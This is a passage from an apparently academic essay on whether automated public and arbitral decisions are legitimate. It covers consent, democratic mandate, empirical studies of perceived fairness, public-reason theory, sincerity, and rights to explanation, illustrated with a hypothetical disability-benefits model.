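Few parties opted in quickly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides had to agree to use it. For comparison, businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against one another with the association in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. At the end of May, the law firm KJK reported in *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system still covered only a narrow class of disputes.

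The association advertises decisions that are 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* attributes those figures to trials. It also reports a projection that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, which would make them 40% to 50% faster. Because of the slow start, the tool's record in real disputes is still weak evidence for or against either set of figures.

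An award's authority comes from the parties' agreement rather than the arbitrator's signature. If an arbitrator signed an award between two builders who had never agreed to arbitration, it would bind neither of them. But if the builders had agreed to accept whatever the software drafted, with no arbitrator involved, each would have a moral duty to keep to the deal, just as if they had agreed to toss a coin, whether or not a court would enforce the result.

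The signature still matters, because parties who opt in are agreeing to a decision by a human arbitrator. If she signs the draft without reading it, the losing party can fairly say they didn't agree to that. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and asks how anyone could detect this if the award contained no obvious errors.

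Under the association's procedure, the parties see the summaries but not the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't compare the draft with what the arbitrator signed. Publishing how often arbitrators change the proposed outcome would reveal only a little about how carefully they review the drafts, because an arbitrator who never changes it may be careless or may be reading excellent drafts. The association could learn more by giving arbitrators practice cases with serious mistakes in the drafts and counting how many of the mistakes they catch.

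### A mandate from voters

Public bodies can't usually rely on agreements like this, but Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. They see the basic problem with power as inequality, since some people get to decide for others. Democracy reduces that inequality by giving citizens equal influence over how their society runs. Unlike accuracy, this explains why the department's refusal has authority and an equally accurate insurer's doesn't.

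One objection is that elected representatives have far more influence than the people who vote for them. Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt reply that institutions can keep representatives answerable to voters. Candidates should campaign on clear policies that bind them once elected, and people need ways to contest representatives' decisions.

Another objection is that voters know too little about machine learning. But a legislature that regulates insurance decides who may sell it, how much capital they must hold and what discrimination is unlawful, and leaves insurers to set premiums. Stone and Mittelstadt think legislatures could similarly set limits for automated systems and leave the technical choices to experts. However, some choices that look technical, such as where to set the department's threshold, are political.

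Wealth also gives some citizens more influence than others, so no real democracy meets the ideal. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and say that legitimacy comes in degrees. That seems right, and it applies to particular laws as well as to whole countries. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions, but the members of Parliament who voted for it probably imagined a computer applying rules that officials had written. The Act may also permit a model that derives its own criteria from past decisions and counts driving to work against people, but the democratic mandate for that model is weaker than it would be if Parliament had debated such models.

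### Passing the mandate on

Even a clear mandate belongs to the department, and no one can hold the model accountable for what it does under that mandate. When a minister lets officers decide claims, voters keep some control because they can remove the government, Parliament can question the minister, and the minister can require officers to explain their decisions and can retrain or dismiss them.

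Nobody can hold a model responsible in that way, but the department can keep the kinds of control that matter most to claimants. It can rerun Pritchard's file, reopen her claim, defend or abandon the threshold, and switch the model off. As long as it can do these things and a named official must respond when it fails to, the mandate doesn't need to pass to the model, because the department is using the model to exercise its own power.

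A department can lose control of its decisions without any change in the law. The supplier's contract might forbid officials to inspect the criteria, or the supplier might retrain the model every month without telling them. Or the department might cut its staff until ten officers are answering for 50,000 refusals a week. The letters would still carry the department's name, but people no voter had authorised would be shaping the decisions, or nobody would be able to correct them. The department remains answerable for decisions it delegates to a model, so it should delegate only as many as it can still answer for.

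### What makes people accept a decision

Consent is an act that changes what people owe each other. Public acceptance, which governments may hope can make up for a weak mandate, is an attitude. A builder can agree to the AI arbitrator while disliking it, and Pritchard can think the department's model reasonable without having agreed to anything.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested what makes people see a legal decision as fair. Each of 1,710 Americans read one of three stories, in which a man loses a dispute over a smudged camera lens, is refused bail or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the stories described both as highly competent. The man either had a hearing or didn't, and the reasoning was either easy to follow or too complex to explain. In the hearing before the algorithm,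 a computer transcribed what he said. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table gives the average effect of each change:

| Change | Three kinds of case | Bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

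A hearing before the algorithm did not have a detectably smaller effect on perceived fairness than a hearing before a human. In the bail experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised fairness ratings by almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so people rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human judge with neither.

Chen and colleagues attributed 29.3% of the penalty to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy, 27.3% to doubts about its thoroughness, 12% to a belief that it understood John's perspective less well, and only 2% to a sense that he had less of a voice. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions that the experiment couldn't check. If the shares are roughly right, evidence that robot judges were more accurate might change the minds of many people who dislike them.

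*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 respondents, that asked about legitimacy directly. Respondents read short descriptions of companies' decisions, such as whom to hire or which songs to suggest. They then used a slider to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to +100.

In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the rating by 43.9 points. Learning that a decision depended partly on race lowered it by 40 to 47 points in the surveys that included this detail, and learning that it depended on the day of the week lowered it by 23 to 35. Procedures mattered much less. Compared with only telling people that a program had made the decision, offering an appeal raised ratings by 4.5 points in one survey and 8.3 in another, but had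 no clear effect in two more. Telling people that the company had done an impact assessment never raised ratings significantly and sometimes lowered them.

Outcomes affect such ratings, which is a reason to be careful with them. A company's right to choose its staff doesn't depend on whether a particular applicant gets the job, so many respondents were probably using "legitimate" to mean something like "good" or "fair". The response to race is more reassuring, because using race to decide whose insurance claim to pay is wrong.

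### When a human signs off

Newer studies focus on systems like the AI arbitrator, in which a person has the last word. An earlier experiment with 572 people, *AI for EU decision making* (2021), found that participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated joint decisions by politicians and AI about the same as existing EU arrangements on process and results, but saw the existing arrangements as the most democratic. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in legal decisions. People rated AI judges as less fair than human ones but rated joint decisions much like human decisions.

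In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation with varying care. Adding the human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the review was minimal. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human check makes a badly flawed system look legitimate.

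Of these results, this one matters most to anyone who wants to infer legitimacy from acceptance. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If 70% of people would accept a court whose judges study each recommendation, and 70% would also accept one whose judges barely glance at them, then knowing that 70% accept a court doesn't help us tell which kind it is, though the losing party would care a great deal about the difference.

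Acceptance is better evidence when people know the relevant facts and respond to them. Martin and Waldman's respondents objected to the use of race because the researchers had told them about it. Claimants can't object to a penalty for driving to work if only the engineers can discover it. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point about Enron and Volkswagen, which had good reputations until the public learned what they had been doing. They add that people question an institution less once it has become part of daily life, and that automated systems can seem more objective than they are.

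Familiarity can lead people to accept AI whether or not they have good reason to. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey by the American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it much more than those who didn't. The regular users may have checked its work and found it sound, or they may have stopped checking. People who already trusted AI may also have been more likely to start using it.

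Low acceptance is still a useful warning, and it gives institutions a practical reason to change, since people may be less willing to comply with decisions they think are unfair. But an average can hide the objections that matter most. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A court that looked only at the overall result would conclude that a quick human check had solved the problem. Under Estlund's test, an objection from a qualified point of view counts however few people share it, so the court would first have to find out why the Black liberal participants were still unconvinced.

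## Public reason: which justifications the people affected must be able to accept

A survey can show how many people object to the department's model, but not which of their objections the department must answer. Some people may have misread a headline, while others noticed a real fault. Theories of public reason offer a way to sort the objections. They hold that a government that coerces people, or withholds money they need, owes them a justification they can accept despite their different religions, moral views and politics. Estlund's test, with its "qualified" points of view, belongs to this family of theories.

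### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

The most influential version comes from John Rawls. As Stone and Mittelstadt summarise his principle, power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reasonable people, in Rawls's technical sense, propose only rules they would accept themselves, and recognise that intelligent, well-meaning people will disagree about hard questions because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. An unreasonable person's rejection doesn't count, much as an unqualified view doesn't count for Estlund.

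The justification must use public reasons, which appeal to common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values such as equal liberty. A religious doctrine doesn't qualify even if it is true, as in Estlund's example of the pope.

Rawls required public reasons only for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, such as who may vote. He thought most political questions were neither, though he still preferred public reasons for them where possible. A benefits model is a borderline case. Rawls thought a just society must ensure all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms, so whether disabled people get any income is arguably a basic question, but whether the threshold should be 40 or 38 surely isn't. Other philosophers apply public reason more widely. Jonathan Quong extends it to ordinary laws, and Gerald Gaus to the moral demands people make of one another.

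### The same reason or different ones

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, these theories share the principle that a coercive law is justified to the public only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. They disagree about whether everyone must have the same reason. On consensus views, such as Quong's, the reasons must be ones that everyone can share, or at least assess by shared standards. On convergence views, which Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend, each person may have a different reason. When one person swaps apples for another's bananas, each has a reason to trade, and neither needs to understand the other's preference. Similarly, a Catholic might support disability benefits because of her church's teaching about the sick, and an economist might support them because the benefits keep people out of hospital.

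Both sides ask what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned better, which philosophers call idealisation. If a law instead depended on what people actually think, anyone could block it out of spite or confusion. Philosophers disagree about how far to take idealisation.

Convergence lets people's private convictions count as reasons to endorse a law, but those convictions can also give them reasons to reject it, so critics worry that hardly any law would survive. Gaus replies that people usually have reason to prefer an imperfect rule to no rule at all.

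### A postcode that lowers a score

Suppose the department retrains its model, and the new version takes 12 points off every claim from one postcode. Joan Pritchard, who lives there, scores 33 instead of 45 and gets nothing. The department defends the deduction with a study in which specialists examined claimants all over the country. Half of those from her postcode met the legal test, compared with 65% elsewhere.

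Vallier distinguishes three tests that such a reason might have to pass:

- A reason is intelligible if other people can see that it is justified for the person who offers it, by that person's own standards.
- It is accessible if they can see that it is justified for that person by standards everyone shares, even if some of them don't adopt the reason themselves.
- It is shareable if, by those shared standards, it is justified for everyone.

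The department's reason is intelligible, even to Pritchard. Its officials want to predict who meets the test, and the postcode helps them do so.

Accessibility is harder to judge. In *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, Badano and Bonotti (2020) interpret it as ruling out gross errors in applying shared standards, such as overlooking a counterexample or giving little weight to an important value. They argue that Rawls mostly held this view. The department's statistics may be sound, but the law entitles anyone who can't walk 50 metres to the benefit, and the deduction counts her neighbours' ability to walk against her. If officials used the postcode only to choose which claimants to visit, they would still assess each person's own condition, so the reason would probably be accessible. Using the postcode to refuse people without a visit ignores the value of individual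 assessment, so in that case the reason probably isn't accessible. The department could answer that a diagnosis is also a statistical guide to how far somebody can walk, but a diagnosis describes the claimant's own body.

The reason isn't shareable, because it gives Pritchard, who knows how far she can walk, no grounds of her own to think that she should be refused.

| Test | Must people share standards? | Must they share the reason? | Refusal because of postcode |
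|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | No | No | Passes |
| Accessible | Yes | No | Probably fails |
| Shareable | Yes | Yes | Fails |

On a convergence view, the deduction is justified only if Pritchard has sufficient reason to endorse it, so passing the first test isn't enough. Gaus's reply about imperfect rules doesn't give her such a reason. She may have reason to prefer a scheme with the deduction to no scheme at all, but the department could keep the scheme and drop the deduction. Gaus thinks that rules with little effect on one another, such as a smoking ban and a corn subsidy, need separate justifications, and the deduction seems to need one separate from the rest of the scheme.

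The department's case might be stronger if we ask what Pritchard would accept without knowing where she lived, as in Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Suppose the deduction prevents 20 wrongful awards across the country and causes 15 wrongful refusals, all in her postcode, so there are five fewer errors overall. Someone who might turn out to be one of those 15 would probably still reject it, since losing the income she needs is much worse than helping to pay for somebody else's undeserved award. More idealisation doesn't always help the department, either. If we imagine that everyone has full information, they know exactly how far Pritchard can walk, so her postcode adds no evidence.

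Kugelberg (2021) suggests a middle position, on which a reason is public if it is accessible either by shared standards or by every citizen's private standards. A rule against leaving sick people destitute might qualify in the second way if every religion and secular philosophy in the country supported it on its own grounds. The postcode deduction seems very unlikely to get such wide support.

### Binns on factual and moral standards

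In 2018, Reuben Binns argued that public reason should constrain organisations that automate decisions. In his main example, a bank's credit-scoring system turns down a loan application. The bank is accountable to the applicant if it has to justify the refusal and faces a penalty, such as having to reconsider, when its justification is inadequate. But the bank and the applicant may disagree about what counts as adequate.

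Any such system relies on factual assumptions, such as that past borrowers are a good guide to future ones, and on moral assumptions, such as that it is fair to judge one person by how others have behaved. Reasonable people can dispute both. If the bank's own standards settle the dispute, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's standards settle it, anyone can veto even an accurate and carefully designed system. Binns concludes that the bank must be able to defend its factual and moral standards on grounds that all reasonable people could accept.

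Including the factual standards improves on theories that discuss only moral ones. In 2011, the European Union's highest court ruled against insurers charging men and women different prices. Women have fewer accidents on average, but being a woman doesn't itself make someone drive carefully. An insurer that relies on the correlation has to defend both the statistics and the view that a correlation is a good enough reason to charge somebody more. The department would have to defend its use of postcodes in the same way.

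The requirement also applies to people who complain. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes the bias. Tenants who lose their advantage have a grievance, but they can't defend it with reasons that others could reasonably accept.

### Whether human minds are just as opaque

A department might object that public reason is too strict a test for its model, since officers often can't give their real reasons either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence of this and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Cox (2026) describes the same debate among lawyers, in which people who favour machines reply to most objections that the human mind is a black box too, and that the critics have shown only a need for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

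The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure gave the best-known answer to this argument from the limits of the human mind. Maclure grants that individual minds are biased and partly opaque, but objects to comparing one brain with one neural network, because societies don't leave important decisions to isolated brains. An officer, for example, works under published guidance, a supervisor may question her, and a tribunal can hear an appeal. These institutions require people to give reasons that others can test, and they catch some of the bad ones. Maclure therefore argues that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities, and derives this duty from Rawls's idea of public reason.

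This is a good answer to anyone who thinks officers' blind spots excuse the model's, but it is a weaker argument against opaque models, because a department can make a model's use subject to many of the same institutions. Officials can defend its design before Parliament, engineers can rerun files, and a tribunal can hear Pritchard's evidence about her walking without knowing how the model produced her score. Maclure accepts that institutions can sometimes solve the problem better than technical tools. Medicine already works partly this way. Doctors have long prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly how it works, and regulators can defend its use by pointing to the trials.

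Institutions may work better on people, though. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and automated decisions are not equally opaque, because people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. An officer who tells a tribunal that one clinic walk proves nothing will find it awkward to rely on one the following week. A program that explains the model's scores does not affect the next score in this way. The department could partly make up for this by requiring its engineers to correct the model whenever it departs from the reasons officials have given in public.

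Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* discusses the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Parents could file objections and go to court, yet the authority wrongly demanded money back from thousands of them. Cofone argues that AI doesn't relieve public bodies of the duty to defend their reasoning, though it can make the duty harder to meet. Having a tribunal is therefore not enough, because somebody has to be able to find the bad reason and bring it there.

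### The system, the rule and the refusal

Public reason could cover the department's decision to use an opaque model, the rules by which the model scores claims, or each refusal. How much the model's defenders have to justify depends on which of these it covers.

The decision to use the model is the easiest to justify. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that organisations should explain what goal an algorithm serves and publish a measure of how well it achieves it, instead of concentrating on explaining particular outputs. The department could say that its model is meant to identify people who can't walk 50 metres, and that it got 990 out of 1,000 test cases right. Citizens could assess that defence by shared standards even if nobody could follow the model's calculations.

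But a model can get good overall results while using a rule that could not be justified on its own. It might be right about 990 cases in 1,000 and still refuse people in Pritchard's postcode for a reason they could reasonably reject. The department should therefore also justify the factors that substantially affect the scores, as far as its engineers can identify them. The engineers may not be able to state the model's whole rule in words, but they can change the postcode in 10,000 files and check whether the scores change.

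Requiring that every citizen could accept every refusal would be excessive, since a legitimate decision can still be wrong. If the department has justified its rules, a refusal that applies them correctly needs no separate public justification, and one that misapplies them should be corrected. Public reason therefore concerns which reasons would be good enough, while Lazar's publicity requirement and the right to explanation that Kate Vredenburgh defends concern what people are entitled to find out.

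### Who has to mean it

Nothing so far requires the model to understand anything. A justification can support a decision as a proof supports a theorem, regardless of who wrote it down or what they were thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have a justifying reason that nobody has ever presented to her. If the 50-metre rule and the evidence about Pritchard's walking justify refusing her, they do so whether or not an officer, a model or anyone else has thought of them.

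*Justifiability and AI* uses the distinction between normative and motivating reasons to argue that justifiability is a worthwhile goal for AI systems, in place of after-the-fact explanations of how they work. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* goes further, suggesting that opaque systems could plausibly meet a legal standard that considers only justification. On this reading, public reason restricts what the department may do to Pritchard but places no requirements on the model's inner states.

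Rawls's own wording seems to require more. In one statement of the principle, citizens may exercise political power only when they "sincerely believe" that others may reasonably accept the reasons they offer. He also described a duty of civility, under which citizens and officials should be ready to explain their political choices to one another in terms of public values. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman has defended a requirement of sincerity in public reason. One argument for it is that insincere reasons make public debate much less useful. If officials defend a deduction with a study they privately think is worthless, critics who refute the study will waste their time, because the officials will carry on as before.

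A language model makes it easy to justify decisions insincerely, because it could write a different defence of the same refusal for every claimant, quoting scripture to a believer and growth forecasts to an economist. Quong objects to convergence views because they let people offer one another reasons they don't believe. Rawls allowed people to argue from beliefs they didn't hold if they were open about it, so an official could tell a Christian claimant what seemed to follow from her faith. A department that secretly tailored its letters would not meet that condition.

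Sincerity requires someone who believes what the letter says, but that need not be the letter's author. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's words can be sincere if she agrees with them. Even if the language model has beliefs, it is a poor candidate for this role because Rawls's duty falls on the people who exercise political power. The supplier's engineers may know which factors affect the scores, but they hold no office and haven't read the letter.

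That leaves the department's own staff. An officer who reads Pritchard's file and the draft letter can sincerely tell her that the clinic walk justifies the refusal. The minister can sincerely defend the 50-metre rule and the use of the model without having heard of Pritchard. If nobody reads the letter before it goes out, no one at the department has any belief about the clinic walk. The minister could then sincerely say only that letters of this kind usually give good reasons, and an honest letter would claim no more than that.

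*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether reasons have to come from the decision-maker. Looking at the habits and rules surrounding a decision can be more informative than asking the person who made it. This seems right if the aim is to discover an injustice. Pritchard would learn more from a study of how the department treats claimants from her postcode than from the officer who signed her letter. But if a researcher finds a good reason for the refusal, the department isn't committed to that reason and could give the next claimant a different one.

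Sincerity also doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the one that produced the decision. The officer may honestly believe that the clinic walk justifies the refusal, without knowing that the postcode produced the score. She satisfies Rawls's wording, which concerns whether others can accept the reason she offers. But if the letter says that the department refused the claim because of the walk, the letter is false. The engineers might know that, and if they do while the officer signs, the department as a whole is hardly sincere.

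### Questions that public reason leaves open

Stone and Mittelstadt object that Binns stretches public reason too far. Rawls limited it to fundamental questions partly because he wanted public reasons to be complete, meaning that they could settle most of the questions people apply them to. People who agree about freedom of speech may disagree about how much bias is tolerable in a hiring program or how often a company should audit it. A court's program for predicting reoffending, for example, can flag people who would never reoffend or clear people who will. Stone and Mittelstadt expect reasonable people to disagree about how to balance these errors, because the answer depends on disputed judgments about what prison does to people's work, health and families, and about how crime harms everyone else.

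They allow two exceptions. The first is for systems with so much influence over major institutions that they may belong to the basic structure of society, as Iason Gabriel has argued. Public reasons are more likely to settle questions about that structure. The second is for systems that affect people who have a lot in common, as members of one profession often do. Neither exception clearly covers disability claimants, who have little in common except their need for the benefit.

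The best reply is that public reason can limit the options without choosing among them. Suppose a department has three ways to decide 10,000 claims:

| Option | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| New model, threshold 40 | 300 | 200 |
| New model, threshold 30 | 120 | 500 |
| Old model, threshold 40 | 450 | 350 |

The old model makes more errors of both kinds than the new model with the same threshold, so nobody has an acceptable reason to choose it unless it is much cheaper. Under public reason, the fact that disabled people rarely vote for the governing party is also not an acceptable reason to choose a threshold of 40. But public reason doesn't settle whether to use 40 or 30. The lower threshold spares 180 people a wrongful refusal but pays 300 more who don't qualify, so anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment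 should prefer it. Reasonable people can disagree about how the two errors compare while appealing to the same values, such as care for disabled people and fairness to taxpayers.

As Badano and Bonotti point out, Rawls thought such stand-offs were normal and that citizens should settle them by voting. Stone and Mittelstadt ask for reasons that no reasonable person would reject, which is close to shareability. Accessibility is a weaker requirement, since people on both sides of a vote can offer accessible reasons. The positions are therefore fairly close. Stone and Mittelstadt rely on democratic authorisation for the detailed questions and accept that public reason may still be needed for the fundamental ones. The remaining dispute is whether public reason also limits what a majority may choose in matters of detail. The example of the vote-counting government suggests that it should.

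But this reply works only if voters or their representatives make the choice, and they haven't made it if the department just keeps the supplier's default threshold.

### Published principles for a model

The same problem arises when a company writes the principles for a general-purpose model. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) discusses the "constitution" that Anthropic then used to train its model Claude. It drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In one stage of the training, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices helped teach Claude which kinds of answer to give. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed their own.

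Abiri thinks that publishing the principles makes the system as a whole less opaque, because people can debate what its developers are aiming for, but does much less to explain any particular decision. Abiri also objects that a private company chose the principles for everyone, and proposes that the public of each country draft a constitution through citizens' assemblies and consultations. Developers would have to use that constitution in training any frontier model operating there.

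Public reason supports only part of this proposal. One of Anthropic's principles was to choose the response that was as harmless and ethical as possible. Hardly anyone could reasonably reject that, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't settle what a model should do about Pritchard's postcode. Gaus points out that people can agree on a list of values, on a rough ranking of them, or on exact trade-offs, and that agreement gets harder at each step. Some people would reasonably oppose any principle precise enough to decide her claim, so it would matter who had the right to choose one. Public drafting could help with that, but it wouldn't guarantee an acceptable result, since a majority could adopt a principle that treats people in poor postcodes as suspects.

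Publishing a principle also doesn't show that the model follows it. If citizens did adopt a rule against using postcodes, the department's engineers would still have to test whether postcodes affected the scores.

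## The duty to explain decisions to the people affected

A department could have a justification for its model that every reasonable citizen would accept, but keep it secret. Joan Pritchard would then have no valid complaint about the department's reasons, but she couldn't tell whether it had any. Philosophers who think the department owes an explanation disagree about whether it owes one to her or to the public, and about what the explanation must contain.

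### From power to explanation

Lazar argues that the department owes the explanation mainly to the public. The argument has five steps:

1. Officials and companies that use AI systems to make decisions about people have power over them. They can shape those people's prospects and options, and the people can't do the same to them.
2. Unless the stakes are overwhelming, power is permissible only if its holders follow proper procedures and have authorisation.
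3. Its holders meet those standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether they do.
4. Nobody can find this out unless the holders can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.
5. So anyone who uses an opaque system to exercise power must be able to explain it.

Proper procedures include published rules, similar treatment of similar cases, and a way to challenge the result.

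The third step, Lazar's publicity requirement, is the controversial one, because it implies that a department that secretly followed every rule would still fall short. One of Lazar's arguments for it is about equality. The department has power over claimants, but claimants, as citizens, can partly make up for this by limiting what the department may do. They can't enforce those limits unless they can see whether the department keeps to them. Lazar concludes that an institution treats people as equals only if they can tell whether it does.

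That seems too strong. If the department secretly takes as much care over Pritchard's claim as over everyone else's, it is more natural to say that it treats her as an equal but doesn't assure her of this. She still has good reason to want that assurance, which may be enough to support a duty to explain.

Lazar also compares authorisation with consent. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only those people, and keeps no record. The next day, strangers start ordering passers-by to pick up litter, and none of them can prove they are constables. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any authority. That is plausible, but badges would solve the problem without explaining why a constable stopped one person rather than another. The example supports a duty to show who authorised a decision, but not a duty to explain how the model produced Pritchard's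 score of 31.

A better argument for the second duty is that officials act in the citizens' name. Lazar imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that relies on models nobody understands. But the horoscope reader has no evidence that horoscopes work. Citizens who adopted a model because it got 990 of 1,000 test cases right would know why they were following it, even if they didn't know how it worked.

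Lazar would require the department to be able to explain which rules the model applies, what data the engineers trained it on, how much each factor contributes, and whether a trivial change to a file would reverse the result. The department would also need a record of who made each choice, leading back to a body that citizens had authorised. It wouldn't have to send any of this to Pritchard, but it would have to be able to produce an explanation on request, often for the system as a whole. If publication would help people cheat, the department could give the explanation to elected representatives in private.

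### A claimant's own right

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with the individual instead. People who live under powerful institutions they can't avoid have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody will tell him what he is accused of.

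On this view, institutions have a duty to tell the people affected by a decision what the relevant rule is, the main reasons for having it and for applying it, and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. Institutions don't have to reveal what motivated a particular official or trace every step of a model's calculation.

Vredenburgh illustrates this with an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $13,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The scheme would count her income as $500 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when she had no work and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people in her position could show their debts were wrong without learning how the system had handled their own files.

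Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the possible objection that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is cheaper to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to do with it, because they wouldn't have known why an employer thought the test was relevant. Many people would need help even with a proper explanation, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free access to experts, such as caseworkers. These experts see many cases, so they can also notice when a mistake recurs.

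Only part of this right would help Pritchard. She can't change the condition of her spine to meet the rules, so advice about qualifying next year is no use to her. But she needs to know that the department relied on the clinic walk so she can dispute it.

Vredenburgh accepts that a simple description of a complex model will be partly inaccurate, and allows more inaccuracy when an institution is handing out benefits than when it is imposing harms or deciding entitlements. In high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, the right rules out an opaque system if people have no opportunity to understand how to comply. Pritchard can't guard against losing points for mentioning that she drives to work if nobody has told her that this can happen. The public 50-metre test therefore doesn't give her that opportunity, though the department might say it does.

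### Reasons that connect the case to the law

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari would require the department to give reasons both to Pritchard and to others with a stake in the decision. On their view, officials get their authority from carrying out what a democratic legislature has decided, so they have to connect each decision to the law and to the facts of the case. Fining a driver because speeders favour her model of car would fail this test, even if she had been speeding. A score based on a claimant's resemblance to past claimants seems to fail it for the same reason.

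They would still let a public body use such a model, as long as it had publicly justified introducing the model and kept automated systems out of the appeals. A claimant who didn't appeal might then never get a reason that applied to her own case, so in practice the public body would have a duty to give reasons only to people who asked for them.

The philosopher John Danaher has a broader worry about rule by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy". He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that opaque systems threaten both. On this view, the department owes everyone it governs an explanation good enough for them to take part, for instance by objecting to the model's criteria before the department adopts them. But few people understand how the government calculates their tax, so a realistic version of this standard would have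 to let them rely on representatives who do.

### Eleven points

Suppose the department also tops up the wages of people in irregular work. Its model adds 2 points for each late report of earnings, 3 for each change of address and 1 for each job in the past year, and refuses anyone who scores 10 or more. Leah Brooks, an agency cleaner, has two late reports, one change of address and four jobs, so she scores 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 and is refused. The department could send her the formula, tell her that with one fewer late report she would have scored 9 and passed, or explain why it counts changes of address.

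Brooks can use the formula to look for mistakes and work out which ones matter. If she never moved, her score should be 8, and she wins. If the department counted one job twice, her score should be 10, and she still loses. She can also plan ahead. If she moves once and has four jobs again next year, she can afford one late report but not two. But she can't tell from the formula why a move should count for more than a late report.

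Computer scientists call the statement about the late report a counterfactual explanation. It is easy to follow, and the department can provide it without revealing how the model works. If Brooks can prove that she sent one of the reports on time, she wins. But she doesn't learn that moves and jobs counted, so if the department had recorded a move that never happened, she wouldn't know to complain. The statement is also a poor guide to next year, because if she is late only once but moves twice and has four jobs, she scores 12.

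Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* that choosing which counterfactual to give someone is a form of power. The department could equally have told Brooks that she would have passed if she hadn't moved, or if she had had two fewer jobs. Depending on which explanation it gave, she might sort out her paperwork, stay with a bad landlord or turn down work.

One of Pamuk's examples is an AI tool that the US State Department began using in 2025 to find foreign students whose social media posts supported terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half of the policy. Suppose officials told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases. Other students would stop using those phrases, and officials still wouldn't have had to defend treating the phrases as support for terrorism.

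Finally, suppose the department explains that it counts moves because people who have just moved often have a new partner whose income they haven't reported. Brooks can reply that she moved because her landlord sold the flat, and that she lives alone. She can also join other tenants in arguing that the rule penalises people who rent. But she can't check her total or tell whether winning the argument would get her the money.

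| What Brooks can do | With the formula | With "one fewer late report" | With the reason for counting moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find mistakes in her record | In any part of it | Only in the late reports | Only in the moves |
| Plan for next year | Yes | Only if nothing else changes | Very little |
| Argue against the rule | Only by guessing its purpose | No | Yes, about moves |

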